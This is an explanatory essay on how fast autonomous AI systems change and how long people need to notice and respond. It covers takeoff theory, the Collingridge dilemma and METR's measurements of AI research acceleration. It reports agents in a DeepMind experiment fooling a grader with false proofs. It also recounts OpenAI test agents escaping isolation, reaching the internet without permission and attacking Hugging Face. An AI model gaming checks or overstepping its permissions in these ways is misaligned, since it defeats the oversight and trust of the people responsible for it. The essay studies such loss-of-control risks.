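# Rapid or gradual change in autonomous systems: time to learn against the risk of losing control

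## What changes in an autonomous system, and what counts as fast or slow

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are a familiar example, and a newer one is the coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read a software project, edit its files and run commands on the owner's computer. These systems usually change after people start using them. Developers give them new abilities, owners loosen their rules, and organisations give them work that employees used to do. Someone has to decide how fast these changes should happen, whether that is a manager setting rules for one team's software or a regulator judging a company's plans.

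People who favour slow change usually argue that it leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. Others worry that slow change is hard to notice, so people can lose control of a system through steps that each looked harmless. Neither argument is easy to assess without knowing what is changing and what "slow" means.

### Ability, permission and reliance

A system's ability is what it can do. Its permission is what it may do without asking. Reliance is how much would fail if people had to manage without the system. These three change at different speeds and for different reasons, as the recent history of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows fairly well.

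An agent's abilities change when its developer releases a new model. In early 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cited an estimate by METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic has released stronger models since. Every user who adopts a new release gets the changes without having to decide anything about the agent's abilities.

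An autonomous system's permissions change when somebody changes a rule. Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. From 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its paid plans start in a mode where a second program, a classifier, checks each action instead. The classifier allows ordinary actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The new default did not change what the underlying model could do.

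Users had been loosening permissions on their own well before that. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one standing rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. For some of these users, the August switch narrowed what the agent could do unchecked, because auto mode sets aside the broadest rules.

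Reliance is harder to see, because the harm from losing a tool shows up only when something breaks, whereas usage figures are easy to collect. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, half of an ordinary working week, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. But people can use a tool heavily without depending on it. A better test is what happens when the tool is unavailable, as it briefly was on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), errors began at 14:00 UTC, a second fault then stopped many users from signing in or opening new coding sessions, and most services were back by 14:59. The log doesn't cover the work that stopped because of these faults.

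The three can also change separately. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy its models could handle and the autonomy people give them. If the gap is real, permission and reliance could increase substantially without a new model, and a regulator who watches only for new abilities would miss the increase.

### Start, length, smoothness and reversal

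Discussions of pace tend to conflate four questions about a change: when it starts, how long it takes, whether it is smooth or sudden, and whether anyone can undo it. The answers are largely independent. Standing rules spread smoothly among Claude Code's users over months, while the new default took effect all at once on a known date. Both changed permissions, and an individual user can reverse either in seconds by deleting a rule or pressing a key combination.

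The starting date is especially confusing in arguments about advanced AI, because "slow" may mean that powerful systems are a long way off or that they will develop gradually once they appear. A person can want these systems to appear early and then develop gradually. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the case for that combination (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks).

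Smooth change can also be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep. Davidson forecast no great jump. He expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems within a year after that. Such a change would look gradual on a chart but leave very little time to respond.

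### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Writers on AI call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it "takeoff". The idea that this period might be short goes back at least to Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* considers a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought people would then not need to invent anything more, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

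This loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which in turn do further research, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. It would start, weakly at first, once AI systems did a useful share of the research, even if they could not outperform everyone at everything. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, reported that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate that research.

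How fast the loop runs depends on more than its existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), modelled it with a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. Bostrom focuses on what happens after "crossover", the point at which most of the effort comes from the system itself. Effort then grows as the system gets smarter. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls, intelligence rises even faster. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall and concluded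 that a fast takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

The argument is weakest on how near crossover is. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates the doubt with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent quicker to use. Its own staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5 percent of their working time, so the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their working time and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible, and it doesn't matter much until a tool takes over a large part of its maker's work. Coding agents have plainly taken over more of that work than a search engine ever did, but the question for any given system is still how much.

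Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead count days, weeks or months as fast and years or decades as slow. Their distinction is closer to the one a policymaker needs, because almost no institution can do anything useful in minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by the economy instead. In his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, the condition would be trivial, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles falls within a four-year period in which it also at least doubles. The definition rests on his expectation that weaker but still very useful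 systems will come first.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. A world that only just met Christiano's condition would go through both doublings in five years, one year longer than a US presidential term. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also notes in its textbook that this takeoff is slow only compared with the alternative. Bostrom would call such a transition moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it slow, so a forecast of "slow" takeoff is unclear unless it gives a number of years.

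History gives some support to using this definition as a dividing line. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over an interval four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Growth has sped up enormously since then with no further cases, so a takeoff that was fast in Christiano's sense would be the first in about five thousand years. Estimates of output that far back are rough, and the record includes no machines that could do research.

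Economic output may also be a poor way to track a takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while it remains too small a part of the economy to affect total growth much. In an invented example, AI starts at a thousandth of world output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. Total growth is then about 3 percent in the first year, 5 in the second, 12 in the third, 44 in the fourth and 145 in the fifth. Output more than doubles in the fifth year after growing only 75 percent over the previous four, so this counts as a fast takeoff even though AI's growth rate never changed.

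Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of fast takeoff, objects more fundamentally. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds, and economic data don't show it coming. Even if that forecast is wrong, a government that waits for growth figures could get its warning late.

### The dilemma of control

Speed matters mostly because it affects what people can still do once they understand a change. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His best-known formulation, quoted in Edge's *What is your favorite deep, elegant, or beautiful explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

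In Collingridge's dilemma of control, the early problem is a lack of knowledge, because a new technology has few users and its harmful effects have not yet appeared. The problem later becomes a lack of power. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and how groups with an interest in keeping it then form and obstruct control. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), recount that he used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less.

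The coding agent's auto mode can be switched off with one setting at any time, but giving it up becomes harder once a company relies on it. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has finished work ready for review by morning. If Nuro went back to manual approval, an agent might stop at its first question and wait until morning for an answer. Another customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-made lists of permitted commands. Such lists go out of date when nobody maintains them, so going back to them could well mean writing them again.

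The dilemma has limits. Collingridge thought that experience with similar technologies could help people avoid the largest mistakes with a new one before they knew its details. Genus and Stirling report that later critics find the division into early and late too simple, because much of the useful steering happens in between. Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose errors show up quickly and are easy to correct, and avoiding decisions that people cannot make in small steps.

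### Learning and drift

That advice assumes, as many writers on AI do, that gradual change gives people time to learn. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that in a slow takeoff safety researchers would know much better what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable, and that public concern might increase the amount of work done by perhaps hundreds of times. These figures are order-of-magnitude guesses, but the mechanism is plausible. CeSIA gives a current example. When somebody finds a way to trick a language model into ignoring its safety training, the developer can fix the next version, as long as there is time to make one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* makes the more cautious claim that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but is not unambiguously safer.

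The opposing claim is that gradual change permits drift, in which small changes accumulate in a system or in the people who supervise it and weaken oversight without anyone having decided to weaken it. Charles Lindblom, the political scientist from whom Collingridge took much of his case for small steps, had already acknowledged that such steps can add up to large changes. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* presents an extreme version of this worry. It describes a thought experiment in which AI begins more or less under control and the Earth has special protection, and concludes, with only moderate confidence, that most ordinary human interests would still die out within decades.

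People can have time to learn about an autonomous system and still risk losing control of it over the same months. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. That looks like learning, since they had worked out where their attention was useful, although The Decoder, reporting on the same study, judged the rise in interruptions to be small. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they evidently read the plans.

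The same users approve 97 percent of its requests to run a particular command. Most such commands are harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after fifty or more requests. They were working in a test environment, where a careless approval did them no harm, and people may well be more careful with their own files. It is harder to explain the decline within a session this way, and that decline is a small, measurable example of drift.

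Anthropic responded by giving the checking to the classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. On the learning view, the system worked as it should, because months of gradual use exposed a weakness and the company corrected it. Someone worried about drift would accept the figures but point out that the correction moved people one step further from the decisions.

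## Measuring how fast the systems are changing

Anyone setting the pace of change for an autonomous system first needs to know how fast it is already changing. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they score models on collections of tests, estimate the length of task a model can finish, or track how much work people delegate to it. Test scores and task lengths measure ability, while the amount of delegated work comes closer to measuring what people allow the systems to do and how much they rely on them. In late 2026, these measures give very different impressions of the same systems, and AI companies hold most of the data that could explain why.

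### Test scores at Anthropic

The most detailed study of the pace of change at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development of new models, and so whether an early, weak form of recursive self-improvement had begun there.

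According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to make the estimate. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, use of AI and the computing power used to train models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list of the data, which also includes measurements from different stages of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models themselves.

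The evidence that METR could publish centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) soon stops being informative because new models get nearly everything right, so the index combines many benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The rate of progress is the slope of a line through the scores of successive models.

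METR found that since October 2025 this slope has been 1.9 times what it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered unpublished evidence and concluded overall that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. This wider range is METR's judgment from all the evidence it saw, not a statistical interval.

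Reasonable alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading number.

Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. So outsiders cannot easily tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration, although the two call for different responses.

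The scale is another source of doubt, because points on an index have no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which is informative only if a point near the top stands for about as much improvement as a point near the bottom. METR also cautions that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that fewer of their tasks are still too hard for the models.

It is even harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers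 described "signs of life". METR measured people working with AI, so its finding does not show that AI is improving itself unattended.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says it withheld this information because it could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible and would be a real downside. Still, outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure but not the main reasons for the 80 percent. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed all this, along with the fact that one of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. The direction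 of the finding seems fairly secure, but the share due to AI deserves much less weight.

The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when automation is a plausible cause and progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has written only that it "may imminently" do so. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed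 an early-warning threshold.

### How much extra work a doubling takes

Cotra argues that a doubling of progress means AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. This argument links test scores to the amount of work that AI is taking over.

Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If the two multiply, their growth rates add. Let c be the growth rate of compute and s the growth rate due to better methods, so that total progress is c + s. To double the total while compute grows as before, methods have to improve at the rate

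2(c + s) − c = 2s + c,

which is 2 + c/s times the old rate. If compute used to contribute between half as much as methods and the same amount, the answer is between 2.5 and 3, which is the range Cotra gives. She then widens it to between 2 and 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments is not growing any faster, the rate of progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times faster would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster and need more effort for each new one.

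She acknowledges that this figure is very uncertain. With equal weights, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods needs about 6 times the labour. It needs about 16 times if labour has a weight of only a third, and about 4 times if the weight is two-thirds. The same doubling on the index could therefore come from quite different amounts of automation.

Self-reports and counts of output do not settle how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw some reason to doubt even those numbers. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period,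 but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a person. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, and it may not be able to work alone for five hours.

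To calculate a horizon, METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully, according to the blog emptysqua.re. Models then attempt the same tasks. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the chance of success is 50 percent. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which is considerably shorter.

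By this measure GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 nearly two hours, before Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In a year, the horizon becomes about 3.3 times as long at the slower rate and eight times as long at the faster one.

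The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. In January 2026 METR acknowledged that even its revised set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. With so few failures, the curve's position depends heavily on the fitting method. In March METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, and older models' horizons by less. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

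That update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but this is much harder when the task is to choose a research direction.

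The time horizon of current AI depends so much on the kind of task and the required reliability that it can hardly be given as a single figure. The table shows some estimates from late 2025 and 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam collected those for OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which gives them as ratios, converted here to minutes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is the source for software work that a machine can easily check.

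| Tasks and models | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | nearly 5 hours |
| METR's tasks, extrapolated to the best models of 1 September (Naam) | 80% | 26.7 hours |
| Easily checked software tasks, best public models of 1 March (Redwood Research) | 50% | a month to several years |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI (Naam) | 80% | about 12 minutes |
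| Work inside Google (Naam) | 80% | about 9 minutes |

The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units, so errors in either measure affect it. Redwood Research's range is one researcher's tentative belief, and it assumes the AI has about the budget a person would need for the same work. But even allowing for large errors, it may be true both that AI can do month-long tasks and that it can be trusted for twelve minutes.

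A longer horizon also doesn't show whether ability arrives smoothly. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that AI's ability at work tasks rises broadly and not in sudden jumps. This is mildly reassuring, since people in most occupations should see a partly competent system before a fully competent one. They would have little warning if long tasks stayed out of reach for years and then became feasible almost together. The finding is of little use for judging how fast ability is rising. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently beginning with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. It warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose results are hard to check.

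### Delegated work

Companies can also measure how much work their staff hand over to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains some of the most detailed figures. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. The research organisation ran its agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked.

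OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, which is easy to misread as how much research they produced. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates 24.8 hours of agent activity per eight-hour human day, including the activity of agents that other agents started. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. But an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its other measures. For instance, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025.

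The rate of human intervention is more informative about autonomy. Over the preceding six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success rate alone would credit the agent with work that a person and an agent did together. High-level planning also remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI's researchers had delegated a great deal of work but still made most of the decisions about what to work on.

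OpenAI published a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents now complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). An organisation that gave its agents the same permissions for both kinds of work would either restrict them too much on the checks or trust them too much with the code.

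The 46 percent figure also helps make sense of Naam's twelve minutes. If agents finish nearly half of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, OpenAI's 50 percent horizon is probably near that range, at least ten times its 80 percent horizon. An 80 percent success rate therefore requires much shorter tasks than a 50 percent rate. Even 80 percent would usually be too low for someone deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work.

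Google's figures show a similar gap between how much work AI does and how much it does with little human input. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25 percent of the company's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and later 75 percent, with human developers reviewing it. In more recent reported figures for Google DeepMind, AI wrote 91.3 percent of code changes, and 11.9 percent were merged into the shared code with little human input.

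The 91.3 percent figure describes who writes software changes at Google DeepMind, and the 11.9 percent figure describes how much a person does before a change takes effect. Because they cover different stages of the work, the first could be cited to show that software development there is nearly automatic and the second to show that people are still in charge. If both are shares of all changes, only about one AI-written change in eight goes through with little human input. The second figure is clearly the better guide to oversight, but it is still rough because it does not show how carefully people reviewed the other changes, and it counts a trivial correction as much as a change to a security system.

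The share of changes that AI writes can grow by less than a tenth before it reaches 100 percent, while the share merged with little human input could grow eightfold. A regulator who tracked only the first share would see progress level off, perhaps just as people were withdrawing from review.

### Forecasts and bottlenecks

Projections from these measurements differ widely. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts considerably after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially.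 They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the group member with the shortest timelines had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

They start from METR's estimate and calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolate in several ways. Extending a straight line through recent improvement in "research taste", or skill in choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated give late 2027, and workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them give mid-2028. Their full model, in which AI speeds up further AI research, gives a median of February 2027.

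The rough agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company and most of the methods extend a recent trend. The February date is probably the least dependable. In August, even the fastest version of the full model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The forecasters kept the model and discarded the simulated histories that did not match METR's figure. That is sensible if the model is basically sound, but the remaining histories come from the far tail of a model that had just been badly wrong. Also requiring them to match a lower estimate for May makes the forecast slower. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

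Naam, who had argued in September that bottlenecks and diminishing returns would restrain AI progress, thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. At 80 percent success, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

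The comparison is slightly uneven because METR's task lengths come from people who succeeded, whereas some of what researchers ask of an agent may be impossible or badly specified, and a person might fail at it too. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. He has little data from Anthropic, which he blames on the company's secrecy. His figures also weaken METR's finding less than they weaken the forecasts built on it. An agent that needs frequent correction can still double the pace of a research group if the corrections take less time than the work would have, though it could not replace the group. Slow growth in the internal horizon is therefore his more important evidence, but four months is a short time to judge a trend.

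The disagreement is also about bottlenecks. As AI takes over some tasks, the remaining ones make up a larger share of research time. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of a project ten times as fast and leaves the last fifth unchanged. The project then takes 28 percent of its former time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the four-fifths instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. OpenAI expects this effect in its own research, and thinks compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

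In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, whose 2023 forecast put about three years between partial and full automation, considers how much METR's result weakens this objection. He splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about the second. If extra labour has already roughly doubled progress, compute for experiments cannot be as severe a constraint as some economists had claimed, though it could still become that severe later. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks an intelligence explosion afterwards is far from inevitable.

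METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against Naam's position and would matter a lot to anyone planning for 2027, but Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis.

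## Estimating how long people need to notice, understand and respond

The speed of an autonomous system matters only relative to how fast people can deal with what it does. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made this comparison early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the common reassurance that machines must remain under human control because people build them and can interfere with them at any time.

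Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does. But he argued that because machines perform many tasks far faster than people, people may work out what a machine was doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer prevent anything. He compared this to a driver who has working brakes and knows how to use them but sees a wall too late to stop.

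The power to stop a machine is also useless without information. Wiener's example was ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because no signals report the position of the limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. If the apprentice had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might drown before he found it.

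People lose control of a system when its harm becomes irreversible before they have responded. Speed alone does not cause this. A pocket calculator calculates faster than its users, but they still control it. The factory owner had six months, which is plenty of time for anyone who counts the stock every week.

Learning time is the time people need to notice the effect of a change, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. In Wiener's examples, the patient and the factory owner fail to notice, the apprentice doesn't understand the remedy, and the driver cannot act in time. None of these examples requires agreement because each machine has one person in charge, but most of the systems that worry people today have many.

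### Noticing and understanding

In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, people learned that AI agents had cheated only after it was over. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 472* that the researchers gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents. The agents could exchange messages and read one another's successful proofs, and were told not to cheat. This simulated conference began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to make the automatic grader accept false proofs. The trick spread, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34.

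Many of the agents noticed the trick quickly. Clark reports that 24 percent refused to cheat and objected, although 62 percent never noticed it. DeepMind had provided a channel for complaints, but nobody was actively monitoring it. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026), people read the complaints afterwards, including a technical report that proposed a fix. By then the report was too late to help the conference.

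The organisers could let the experiment run because they had isolated it. The result therefore doesn't prove that an alert team would have failed, but it does show how little time such a team would have had. Counting solved problems would also have given only a weak warning. The agents solved one problem about every 92 seconds before the discovery and one about every 48 seconds after it, a less than twofold increase that a supervisor could easily have attributed to good teamwork. Which problems they solved was a better clue, since some were conjectures that nobody had proved.

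The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took days rather than minutes. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when agents running on them escaped their isolated environment and attacked other systems. People saw parts of this several times but didn't understand what was happening.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team first saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant that observation was. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

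The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own servers and disclosed it on 16 July. Elcomsoft, a maker of forensic software, recounts that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible or who was running it. OpenAI could have answered both questions but did not know that its own agents were involved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate. It connected the two events the next day, began containment, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

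OpenAI therefore took about a day to get from the alert to containment, but the alert came eight days after the compromise began and more than seven weeks after the first sighting. The longest delay came before anyone connected the signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is probably true, although signals look clearer once the outcome is known, and a company running thousands of agents must see a lot of odd behaviour that never leads to an incident. The dates also come from OpenAI's own account, and Forlini notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July.

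Once investigators know who was responsible for such an incident, they still have to find out why it happened. METR wants them to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause. They might have to reproduce the behaviour, or retrain a model without some of its data to see what changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

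Even reading the record of the agents' actions takes a long time. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 18 eight-hour days to read them all.

### Agreeing before the event

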